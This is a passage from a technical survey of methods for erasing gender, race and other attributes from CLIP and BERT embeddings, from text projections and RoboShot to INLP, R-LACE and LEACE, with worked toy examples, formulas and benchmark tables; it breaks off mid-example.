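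Their alternative removes only the differences between group prompts, and only partially. It keeps a fraction $t$ of the attribute, chosen so that $t$ equals the loss in similarity to the original embedding, measured as a fraction of the maximum loss. When the attribute component is small, $t = (1 - t)^2$, so about 38% remains. The method also edits image embeddings. On Flickr30K, it reduced MaxSkew to 11.8, and the correct image stayed in the top five 90.4% of the time. Editing only the text embeddings gave a MaxSkew of 13.3.

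Apart from the effects of rescaling, once an attribute has been completely projected out of the text weights, projecting the images along the same directions doesn't change the scores. Bias in the image embeddings therefore can't explain why a complete text-only projection does worse, although Lian and colleagues give this explanation for text-only methods in general. Their own method benefits from a second edit because the first is partial. If 38% of the attribute remains in both embeddings, about 15% of its contribution to the dot product remains.

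Projection did better in a retest on CelebA searches, with results reprinted in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025). The gap between the gender mix of the retrieved images and that of the dataset fell from 0.114 for unedited CLIP to 0.071 with plain projection and 0.059 with calibrated projection. MaxSkew fell from 0.294 to 0.252 with plain projection and 0.260 with calibrated projection.

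In the most recent comparison, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, applied Chuang and colleagues' method to a ViT-B/16 model and measured MaxSkew on three sets of photographs:

| Attribute | Text embeddings | UTKFace | FairFace | FACET | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Unedited | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3 |
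| Gender | Debiased | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.1 |
| Age | Unedited | 0.421 | 0.657 | 0.744 | 68.3 |
| Age | Debiased | 0.578 | 0.777 | 0.635 | 66.4 |

Skew fell in three cases and rose in three. The 3-point drop on ImageNet is more informative, since hardly any of its 1,000 classes relate to gender or age. An edit that removed only gender information should not affect a class such as "teapot", so the drop suggests that the matrix also removes information that distinguishes ordinary objects.

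### Editing some prompts and not others

Bolukbasi and colleagues could leave "queen" unedited because they worked from a list of words. A single matrix for all prompts edits "male doctor" in the same way as "doctor", and in the toy space the contrast projection turns "male doctor" and "female doctor" into the same vector. Lian and colleagues fed edited text embeddings to Stable Diffusion and had annotators check the pictures for prompts that named a gender. On the five such prompts whose pictures matched the text worst, annotators judged the gender correct in 75.4% of pictures without an edit, 53.4% with plain projection and 56.6% with calibrated projection.

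Han and colleagues decide for each query whether to debias. They compare the best match's similarity to the query with its average similarity to prompts about protected groups. If the first exceeds the second by less than 0.02, the method adjusts the text encoder towards a balanced mix of results, then resets it before the next query. MaxSkew for gender on FairFace fell from 0.218 to 0.080, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%. The rise probably comes partly from the larger CLIP model that supplies feedback during these adjustments. The method is also much less simple than a projection because it needs labelled faces and several training steps per query.

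Sparse autoencoders allow selective edits without retraining the encoder for each query. *SEM* (2026) breaks a text embedding into learned features, adjusts those linked to the bias and preserves those relevant to the query. It uses a separate autoencoder with 16,384 features for each CLIP model. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) trains a similar autoencoder, with 20 active features per input, on either the text encoder or the image encoder.

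Setting feature $k$ to zero subtracts $z_k D_k$, the feature's activation times its vector, from the embedding. Prompts that do not activate the feature are unchanged, which should protect "teapot". But the subtraction generally differs from removing the embedding's full component along $D_k$, because the vectors of other features can point partly the same way. Suppose the gender feature is $(0, 1)$, with positive numbers for male, and a "nurse" feature is $(0.8, -0.6)$. The prompt "nurse" may activate only the second. Setting the gender feature to zero then changes nothing, and the embedding keeps a gender component of $-0.6$, which a projection would remove. Bărbălau and colleagues found a similar difference when editing image embeddings. Projecting out a direction built from the gender-related features reduced the gender imbalance in CelebA searches more than setting the same features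 to zero did.

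## Debiasing the image embeddings as well

Editing a classifier's text weights changes only the scores that use those weights. A photo library may also use its stored image embeddings to find similar pictures, group them or train new classifiers. Those embeddings still encode gender, so a search for pictures similar to one of a man favours men. Editing the embeddings once would affect every later use. Researchers can also learn an image direction from labelled photographs, which helps when an attribute is hard to put into words.

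For scores against text, though, projecting the images does the same as projecting the text, and this equivalence extends to many other edits. Suppose an edit replaces each image embedding $x$ with $Mx + b$, where the matrix $M$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every image. The score with a text embedding $t$ is then

$$t\cdot(Mx+b) = (M^\top t)\cdot x + t\cdot b.$$

Multiplying the text embedding by $M^\top$ and adding the constant $t\cdot b$ to the score would give the same scores. For a single query, the constant cannot change the order of the images, but in a classifier it can change which class scores highest.

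### Harmful and helpful cues

RoboShot takes its directions from text and applies them to images. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, ask a language model how waterbirds and landbirds differ in spurious ways. An answer such as "water background" and "land background" gives a text contrast $v$. A second question, about the birds' true characteristics, gives a helpful contrast $u$, for instance between long and short beaks. RoboShot deletes the image's component along each harmful direction and then doubles its component along each helpful one:

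$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{x\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{x\cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\,u.$$

Their worked example has two coordinates. The first is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for landbirds and negative for waterbirds. A landbird over water has the embedding $(0.7, 0.3)$. The class weights are $(0.4, -0.6)$ for "waterbird" and $(-0.4, 0.6)$ for "landbird", so the scores are 0.10 and −0.10, and the classifier wrongly picks "waterbird". Deleting the slightly inaccurate background direction $(0.9, 0.1)$ changes the embedding to $(-0.02, 0.22)$ and the scores to −0.14 and 0.14. Then strengthening the bird direction $(0.1, 0.9)$ changes the scores to −0.26 and 0.26.

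The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Image embeddings | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 27.9 (80.7) | 27.3 (88.7) | 72.7 (80.1) | 74.3 (80.6) |
| Harmful cues removed | 50.4 (82.0) | 35.8 (82.7) | 81.5 (85.2) | 82.8 (85.9) |
| Helpful cues strengthened | 30.2 (82.6) | 29.8 (88.3) | 71.3 (79.6) | 73.1 (80.0) |
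| Both | 54.4 (83.0) | 45.2 (79.9) | 80.5 (84.8) | 82.6 (85.5) |

Most of RoboShot's gain came from removing harmful cues. Also strengthening helpful cues added 4 to 9 points on Waterbirds but slightly lowered the result on CelebA. RoboShot applies the same matrix to every image embedding and then rescales, so making the same edit to the class weights instead would have given the same predictions.

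The method's performance depends heavily on the quality of the cues. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, cues from ChatGPT gave the 54.4% in the table, while cues from three weaker language models gave 32 to 40%. On ALIGN, another dual-encoder model, the method lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.3% to 41.0%.

### A direction for each query

The gender direction for nurses may differ from the one for babies. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes a new edit for each query's text embedding. It leaves the image embeddings unchanged but uses labelled images to decide on the edit.

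For "a picture of a nurse", a language model first writes versions that name a gender. The method projects out the differences between these versions and the original query, along with general prompts such as "a picture of a man". It then finds the 100 labelled reference images of each gender that best match the query. If $m$ is the difference between the two groups' mean embeddings and $z'$ is the query after the first step, the final query is the closest vector to $z'$ that is equally similar, on average, to both groups. Gerych and colleagues' formula for it simplifies to

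$$z^* \propto z' - \frac{z'\cdot m}{m\cdot m}\,m.$$

Debiasing the image embeddings uses another orthogonal projection, along a direction that comes from images and changes with the query. It addresses a weakness of text-only projection, which can leave much of the image difference in place when the text and image directions differ.

Gerych and colleagues tested searches of FairFace with negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". The figures are MaxSkew relative to the collection's own mix of people:

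| Query embedding | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.338 | 0.300 | 0.808 | 0.772 |
| Plain projection | 0.520 | 0.155 | 0.808 | 0.744 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.797 | 0.717 |
| BendVLM | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.553 | 0.462 |

BendVLM did much better than the two text-only projections, but its reference images were the other half of the same dataset. A collection with different lighting, poses or clothing would be a harder test.

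Debiasing for one attribute can also increase bias in another. When the researchers debiased searches about hair colour for gender, MaxSkew for race rose from 0.606 to 0.837. With the image step alone, it was 0.594, so the text projection seems to cause the increase, perhaps because the prompts about gender also contain information related to race. (The paper prints these numbers under KL divergence, its other measure, but KL divergence cannot exceed MaxSkew, so the column headings are probably swapped.)

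### Neutral values

*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) describes SFID, a method that replaces parts of an embedding instead of deleting them. The directions it edits are the embedding's own coordinates. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns to predict gender from the embeddings of labelled FairFace photographs. SFID then replaces each of the 50 coordinates most important to the forest's predictions with its average over images whose gender the forest predicts with low confidence. The same procedure edits the text encoder's embeddings, using labelled biographies.

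SFID would work perfectly in the toy space, where one coordinate encodes only gender. In a real model, gender may be spread over several coordinates that each also encode part of the doctor concept.

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of mixing. Among the 100 most predictive coordinates for each attribute, gender and race shared 37, age and gender 31, and age and race 20. Two random sets of 100 out of 512 would share about 20, so the overlap between age and race is about what chance would produce. For gender, 40 of the top 100 coordinates in FairFace were also in the top 100 in FACET, so coordinates chosen on one set of photographs transfer only partly to another. After SFID, a linear classifier could still predict gender almost as well as before.

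Removing coordinates has worked little better than replacing them. Han and colleagues tested CLIP-clip, which removes the coordinates most closely related to the attribute. MaxSkew for age fell only from 0.421 to 0.393 on UTKFace and from 0.657 to 0.643 on FairFace, and did not fall on FACET.

Zhao and colleagues' alternative, SPD, learns directions from labelled images. It repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and projects out the directions that the classifier uses, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. It then restores a neutral value along those directions. If the rows of $U$ are the deleted directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, and $\bar x_{\text{low}}$ is the mean of images whose attribute is hard to predict, the result is

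$$x'' = x - U^\top U x + U^\top U\,\bar x_{\text{low}}.$$

The restored part is the same for every image, so it cannot bring back gender or any useful information that varied along the deleted directions. Adding it raised accuracy on FACET by 0.3 to 1.3 points across three models and hardly changed the difference between genders. The constant $t\cdot b$ that it adds to each class's score could explain that gain.

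Replacing a component usually changes the embedding's length. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IsoAct*, avoid this by rotating each image embedding. They find a direction $u$ that separates labelled groups, and write $p = x\cdot u$ for the image's component along it, $p_n$ for a neutral value and $h$ for the rest of the embedding, rescaled to length 1. The edited embedding is

$$x' = p'u + \sqrt{1-p'^2}\,h, \qquad p' = (1-\alpha)p + \alpha p_n.$$

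With $\alpha = 1$ and a neutral value of zero, this is ordinary projection followed by rescaling.

The rotation had little effect on retrieval. After the researchers fitted both methods to FairFace, the success rate of searches on Flickr30K was 98.9 to 100.0% of the original with IsoAct and 98.7 to 99.4% with SPD, which does not preserve length.

### Demographic disparity on FACET

Demographic disparity is the average gap between two groups in how often a model predicts each class. For $K$ classes and groups $a = 0$ and $a = 1$,

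$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|P(\hat Y = k \mid a=1) - P(\hat Y = k \mid a=0)\big|,$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class. Zero is not always the right target. If 6% of the women in a collection and 2% of the men are nurses, a perfect classifier has a gap of 4 points for "nurse".

Jung and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both give this formula for their tests on FACET, which has 52 occupations, but their reported values of around 10 or 11 are too high to come from it. Each demographic group's prediction rates add up to 100%, so the 52 gaps add up to at most 200% and average at most 3.8%. The reported values are probably gaps in recall (the share of each occupation's images that the model recognises), which is how Jung and colleagues describe the measure in words.

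The following results all come from Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Skew is calculated from the top 100 results for captions with the gender removed:

| Model and embeddings | FACET accuracy (%) | FACET gender gap (points) | Flickr30K, right image first (%) | Flickr30K skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unedited | 51.9 | 11.1 | 57.2 | 0.188 |
| ResNet-50, SFID | 50.9 | 9.6 | 56.9 | 0.141 |
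| ResNet-50, SPD | 51.4 | 9.6 | 57.0 | 0.118 |
| ViT-B/32, unedited | 52.2 | 11.6 | 58.9 | 0.172 |
| ViT-B/32, SFID | 52.1 | 10.2 | 58.5 | 0.074 |
| ViT-B/32, SPD | 51.3 | 9.9 | 59.7 | 0.070 |

Both methods made retrieval less skewed with little downside, but most of the gender gap on FACET remained. Neither method was clearly better, because their gaps differ by at most 0.2 points and each gap has a standard deviation of about 0.8.

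Lian and colleagues got a less favourable result for SFID on FACET with ViT-L/14, using their own measure of the recall gap. SFID raised the gap from 8.9 to 9.3, while RoboShot lowered it to 8.5 and their own method lowered it to 8.3. Their method also kept F1 almost unchanged (70.7 compared with 70.8), while the other two lowered it to about 69. They blame SFID's result on its training data, FairFace, which shows only faces, whereas FACET shows whole people. That cannot be the full explanation, because SFID also learned from FairFace in the tests where it helped.

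### What the utility guarantee covers

Lian and colleagues' method, which partly removes the differences between group prompts from both images and text, comes with a guarantee that the edit preserves similarities. Let $e_I$ and $e_T$ be the original image and text embeddings, and $u_I$ and $u_T$ the edited ones. The change in their similarity has the bound

$$|u_I\cdot u_T - e_I\cdot e_T| \le \sqrt{2(1-u_I\cdot e_I)} + \sqrt{2(1-u_T\cdot e_T)}.$$

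Each square root is the distance that one embedding moves. The closed-form solution limits both distances, so it also limits the change in similarity.

The bound is too loose to guarantee good search results. If each edited embedding has a cosine of 0.99 with its original, the similarity between two of them could still change by up to 0.28. In CLIP, a matching caption is on average only about 0.15 more similar to an image than a random caption is. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the geometry, not F1 or retrieval accuracy. Their measured results are better evidence that the method does little harm.

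Editing only the images gave a MaxSkew (multiplied by 100) of 13.4 on Flickr30K, almost the same as the 13.3 from editing only the text. Because the dot product is symmetric, similar results would be expected if the two edits use similar directions.

### Losing task content

The main objection to all these methods is that an attribute's direction may also contain information the task needs. If nurses in the labelled photographs are mostly women, the direction from men to women may include uniforms and hospital rooms. Removing that direction then makes nurses of both genders harder to recognise. Removing more directions increases the risk. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for race instead of five, gender and age also became much harder to predict.

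The methods limit this loss in different ways. RoboShot strengthens helpful cues by doubling their components, but this cannot restore what the projection deleted. BendVLM first applies a text projection, which may already remove too much, and then makes the smallest change to the query that equalizes the two groups' average similarities. SPD removes only a few directions, and Lian and colleagues keep part of the attribute. None of these methods uses class labels to make the edit, so none can determine which part of a direction the task needs.

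Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested the problem on UrbanCars, a two-class vehicle dataset with two spurious attributes, the background and an object beside the car. They edited CLIP's image embeddings in several ways and trained a linear classifier on each version. One method, PRISM-mini, deletes text directions for attributes that a language model proposes. The worst group here is among the images where both attributes are misleading:

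| Image embeddings | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.2 | 38.7 |
| RoboShot | 72.4 | 8.1 |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8 | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini, given the true attributes | 76.6 | 21.0 |
| Mertia and colleagues' learned matrix | 90.6 | 81.2 |

The text-based edits did worse than no edit. Replacing the language model's guesses with the right attributes helped, so the guesses were part of the problem, but the edited embeddings still did far worse than the unedited ones.

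Mertia and colleagues suggest that deleting one text direction leaves part of the other because the two overlap, with a cosine of 0.58. But an exact projection that deletes both directions leaves neither, however much they overlap. A better explanation seems to be that the projection also removes information about the class. According to Lian and colleagues, PRISM-mini deletes the directions of whole prompts, which name the class as well as the attribute. The text directions may also differ from the corresponding image directions, in which case deleting them would leave some of the background for the new classifier to use.

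In the same study, SEM, which edits text embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, reached 61.3% on the worst group as a zero-shot classifier, so the result is not evidence against every edit that uses text.

Mertia and colleagues' own method needs no description of the attribute. It looks for pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar embeddings. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of the 986 pairs it selected shared the background, the object or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns one matrix $W$ for all images. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between images $i$ and $j$ after the matrix is applied, it minimizes

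$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\max(0,\ s_{ij}-m_1) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max(0,\ m_2-s_{ij}).$$

$\mathcal P$ contains similar pairs from different classes, and $\mathcal Q$ contains dissimilar pairs from the same class. The first term pushes the pairs in $\mathcal P$ apart until their cosine falls to $m_1$. The second pulls the pairs in $\mathcal Q$ together until their cosine rises to $m_2$.

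On Waterbirds, a linear classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.0% with this matrix, 73.7% with unedited embeddings and 63.6% with RoboShot. When CLIP classified images using text prompts, the matrix raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 82.0%, compared with 41.9% for RoboShot. This second comparison is uneven because the matrix is learned from a labelled training set, while RoboShot uses no class labels.

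The method also needs some images that break the usual correlation between bird type and background. If every waterbird were shown over water and every landbird over land, no pair from different classes would share a background. Training could then push apart birds that look alike for legitimate reasons.

### When gender should stay

A search for "a male nurse" should use gender. Gerych and colleagues suggest leaving such queries unedited, which is easy because a language model or a word list can detect them. Stored images are harder because their embeddings are edited before anyone knows the future queries. To serve both queries that specify gender and queries that don't, an image library would have to keep the original embeddings alongside the edited ones.

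*BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the image itself to decide whether to remove gender information. It works on the internal representations of LLaVA, a chatbot that describes images, rather than on CLIP's final embeddings. To find the gender directions, the researchers compared 5,000 pairs of synthetic pictures that differ mainly in the person's gender and took the directions along which the pairs differ most. If a new input has only a small component along the first of these directions, BioPro treats the gender as unclear and projects the gender directions out. Otherwise, it leaves the representation unchanged.

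They tested this on COCO photographs in which annotators either could or could not tell the person's gender. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5's captions used gendered words:

| Method | Gender unclear (%) | Gender clear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.2 | 80.3 |
| Project every image | 20.3 | 61.9 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 |

Ideally, the first figure would fall to zero and the second would stay at 80.3%. BioPro kept more of the gendered words for clear cases than projecting every image did, but still lost almost 12 points. The strength of the gender component therefore only roughly separates clear cases from unclear ones. Lin and colleagues also note that a linear projection may not fully separate gender from other content.

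The rule suits captions, where the aim is to avoid guessing gender. It is less suitable for an occupation classifier, which should not use gender to recognise a nurse even when the person's gender is obvious. BioPro would leave gender in the embeddings of those images.

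## What it means to remove an attribute from an embedding

"Removing gender" means different things in the methods described so far. Deleting a text contrast from the class weights makes one classifier insensitive to one direction. BendVLM makes one query equally similar, on average, to photographs of men and of women. Someone who shares a set of embeddings may want the much stronger guarantee that nobody can work out a person's gender from them.

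The table separates five such claims. In it, $x$ is the embedding after any edit, $w$ is a classifier's weight vector (for two classes, the difference between their weight vectors), and $v$ is the direction that the edit removes. The vector $m$ is the mean image embedding of one group, such as men, minus the mean for the other group.

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| The classifier ignores a direction | $w\cdot v = 0$ |
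| The classifier has equal average scores | $w\cdot m = 0$ |
| Linear guardedness | No linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess |
| Independence | $x$ has the same distribution in both groups |
| Independence within classes | Among images of the same class, $x$ has the same distribution in both groups |

Independence implies linear guardedness, which in turn implies equal average scores. Ignoring a direction and independence within classes do not fit into this order.

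### What remains after removing a text direction

Photographs of men and women may differ in ways that a text contrast for gender leaves out. To show this, the toy space needs a fourth coordinate for hair length, with positive numbers for short hair:

| Input | Doctor | Gender | Modality | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average image of a man doctor | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Average image of a woman doctor | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.3 |
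| Text: "doctor" | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.1 |

If "male doctor" and "female doctor" have the same hair coordinate, the direction of the text contrast is $v = (0, 1, 0, 0)$. The difference between the image means is $m = (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6)$, which has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with $v$. The unedited prompt "doctor" scores −0.09 with the average man and −0.31 with the average woman. Projecting out the text contrast changes the prompt to $(1, 0, -1, 0.1)$ and the scores to −0.17 and −0.23. The scores no longer depend on an image's component along $v$, but men still score 0.06 higher on average because the prompt has a weight of 0.1 on hair length.

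A classifier can also produce equal average scores while using the text contrast. For example, with a weight of 0.3 on gender and −0.4 on hair length, the two differences cancel because $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.4 \times 0.6$.

In general, if $v$ has length 1 and a cosine of $c$ with $m$, the projection deletes a component of length $|c|\,\|m\|$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the rest has length

$$\|m - (m\cdot v)\,v\| = \|m\|\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

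In the toy space this is 0.6. The remainder shrinks slowly as the directions get closer. A cosine of 0.95 leaves 31% of the difference, and 0.99 leaves 14%.

How much the remainder matters depends on who uses the embeddings. A particular class weight may have almost no component along the remaining difference, but someone who trains a probe can choose the weights. Suppose hair length is normally distributed within each gender, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The remaining difference of 0.6 is then four standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the groups identifies gender correctly 98% of the time. The projection therefore barely hinders the probe, even though it removes the larger component of the difference.

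### When no linear predictor can succeed

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) say that an embedding linearly guards an attribute if no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, such as "60% likely to be a man" for every image. This must hold for every convex loss, including the one logistic regression minimizes. They proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same mean embedding, which for two groups means $m = 0$.

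One half of the proof replaces each embedding with the mean of its group. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that this cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If the group means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every image, so its original expected loss was no lower than that of a constant guess.

The other half shows that unequal means always give a linear predictor something to use. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the images show men, and logistic regression starts from the best constant guess with all its weights at zero. The derivative of its expected loss with respect to the weights is

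$$-p(1-p)\,m.$$

Unless $m = 0$, a small step towards $m$ lowers the loss.

The means are also equal exactly when every linear classifier has the same average score on both groups. If an edit multiplies embeddings by a matrix $P$, the difference between the means changes from $m$ to $Pm$. A text projection therefore guarantees linear guardedness only if $m$ is a weighted sum of the directions it removes. Text contrasts are constructed without images, so their construction doesn't ensure this. Adding prompts helps only if the directions they add happen to account for more of $m$.

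Hand-picked directions failed in a similar way for word embeddings. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed the differences between the words in each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gendered pairs. A linear classifier could still tell male-biased words from female-biased words with 80.7% accuracy. When they instead removed ten directions learned from labelled words, accuracy was 54.4%.

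The phrase "no linear predictor" overstates what equal means guarantee, because a linear rule can still guess the attribute accurately. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate, which is 1 for 90% of men and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of women and 9 for the rest. Both means are zero, but guessing "man" when the coordinate is positive and "woman" when it is negative is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes on the other 10%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking people by the attribute when the means are equal.

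Rescaling embeddings after erasure can also undo the guarantee. In this example, rescaling every embedding to length 1 turns each one into 1 or −1, and the group means become 0.8 and −0.8. With CLIP, erasure should therefore come after any rescaling.

### Iterative nullspace projection and R-LACE

*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the procedure behind Zhao and colleagues' SPD. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects the classifier's weight directions out of the embeddings, and repeats until no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than always guessing the most common group.

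An example with two coordinates shows why one round of deleting a classifier's direction may not be enough. Let $s$ be 1 if the person in a photograph has a stethoscope and −1 if not, and let $g$ be 1 for men and −1 for women. All four combinations are equally common, and the embedding is $(s,\ s+g)$. The best classifier for gender subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives exactly $g$, so its direction is $(-1, 1)$. The difference between the mean embeddings of men and women is $(0, 2)$. The cosine between these two vectors is 0.71, and deleting the classifier's direction leaves 71% of the mean difference's length. Removing the rest of the gender information takes a second round, which also deletes the information about the stethoscope.

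INLP can need hundreds of rounds. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from the language model BERT. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that removing only a limited number of directions can leave some linear signal.

R-LACE avoids the long sequence by choosing the projection and the classifier together. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a game between them. With $a_i$ for the attribute of example $i$ and $\ell$ for the loss, the problem is

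$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_i \ell\big(a_i,\ \theta\cdot Px_i\big).$$

R-LACE trains the classifier's weights $\theta$ to minimize the loss and chooses the projection $P$, which may delete only $k$ directions, to maximize it. The set of allowed projections is hard to search because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE also allows mixtures during training. It alternates small steps for $\theta$ and $P$, returning $P$ to this larger set after each step.

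The researchers tested both methods on BERT embeddings of short biographies. Guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time:

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |

Removing one well-chosen direction hid the attribute as well as removing a hundred, and it reduced accuracy on professions much less. By the theorem about equal means, one direction is enough for two groups because there is only one difference between their means to remove. An even simpler method is to remove that difference directly, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. On word embeddings, it hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and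 changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### LEACE and whitening

Mean Projection makes the group means equal, but it can delete more than necessary. In the stethoscope example, it deletes the whole second coordinate, although half of that coordinate's variance comes from the stethoscope. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change, measured by average squared distance, of any linear edit that equalizes the means. The edit may also add a constant. Its formula is

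$$r(x) = x - W^{+}QW(x-\mu).$$

Reading from right to left, LEACE

- subtracts the overall mean $\mu$,
- multiplies by $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings,
- keeps only the part along the differences between the group means, using the orthogonal projection $Q$, and
- reverses the multiplication with $W^{+}$ and subtracts the result from $x$.

Multiplying by $W$, called whitening, stretches and compresses the embeddings until they have the same variance in every direction. (The symbol $^{+}$ means the inverse, or the nearest equivalent if some directions have no variance.) In the whitened space, the direction between the group means is also the direction of the best least-squares predictor of the attribute. Projecting out this direction orthogonally removes the information a linear predictor could use and leaves anything uncorrelated with that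 information unchanged.

With two groups and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{m^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m}\,m.$$

The fraction is the output of the best linear predictor, up to a constant factor. LEACE uses the predictor to estimate how much of the attribute an embedding contains, then moves the embedding along the mean difference by that amount. In the example, the predictor recovers $g$ exactly, so LEACE subtracts only $g$:

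| Method | Result for $(s,\ s+g)$ | Average squared change | Equal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $(s+g/2,\ s+g/2)$ | 0.5 | No |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | 3 | Yes |
| Mean Projection | $(s,\ 0)$ | 2 | Yes |
| LEACE | $(s,\ s)$ | 1 | Yes |

LEACE measures the attribute along one direction and moves the embedding along another, so it is usually an oblique projection, not an orthogonal one. Applying its matrix to CLIP's class weights instead of the image embeddings would therefore generally give different scores.

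LEACE also handles attributes with more than two values. When Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's representations, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

These guarantees apply only to the data used to compute the edit. The means of new images will differ slightly, and He and colleagues show that the squared error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. They also warn that a linear probe fitted and tested on the same data as LEACE scores exactly at chance by construction, so its score is not evidence about new images.

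### From linear guardedness to independence

A linearly guarded embedding can still reveal the attribute perfectly. Suppose the embeddings of women are at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and those of men at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, with all four points equally common. Both groups have a mean of zero, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

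*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar arrangement to show that even a linear classifier's predictions can leak the attribute. If a classifier has four classes and uses the four points as its class weights, the predicted class shows which quadrant an embedding is in, and therefore the gender. This is possible because picking the highest of several linear scores is not a linear operation. The result matters for CLIP because zero-shot classifiers often have many classes. The paper proves that a two-class classifier cannot leak a two-valued attribute this way, but the proof assumes guardedness against predictors that apply a threshold. Equal means do not ensure this kind of guardedness, as the example with the numbers 1 and −9 showed.

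An embedding hides an attribute from every possible predictor only if the two are independent. One test for independence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses in its erasure method. Ordinary covariance measures whether linear functions of the embedding vary with the attribute. HSIC sums the squared covariances for a large family of nonlinear functions, and for suitable families it is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent.

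Akbari and colleagues explain that adding nonlinear features to the embedding and then erasing the attribute linearly prevents only linear predictors that use the new features from recovering it. In the four-point example, the extra feature could be the product of the two coordinates. Linear erasure would delete the product, but anyone could multiply the two remaining coordinates to recover it.

Methods that aim for independence need stronger assumptions. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to produce an erased embedding and another to rebuild the original from the erased embedding and the attribute. They proved that the erased embedding retains everything except the attribute if it is independent of the attribute and the rebuilding is perfect. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of all other content.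 This assumption fails if, for example, the attribute is gender, the women in the photographs have longer hair, and hair length counts as other content. Training on a finite sample also only approximates independence and perfect rebuilding. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a function that guarantees perfect erasure, but only if the distribution of the embeddings is known and the embeddings have finitely many possible values.

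Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear model from recovering the attribute without destroying useful content, unless the method's designer knows in detail how the data are generated. They note that, in the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

### Independence within each class

Even full independence does not prevent a reader from combining the embedding with other information. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of nurses and doctors, and half of each are women. An edited embedding consists of a single number:

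| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | 0 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

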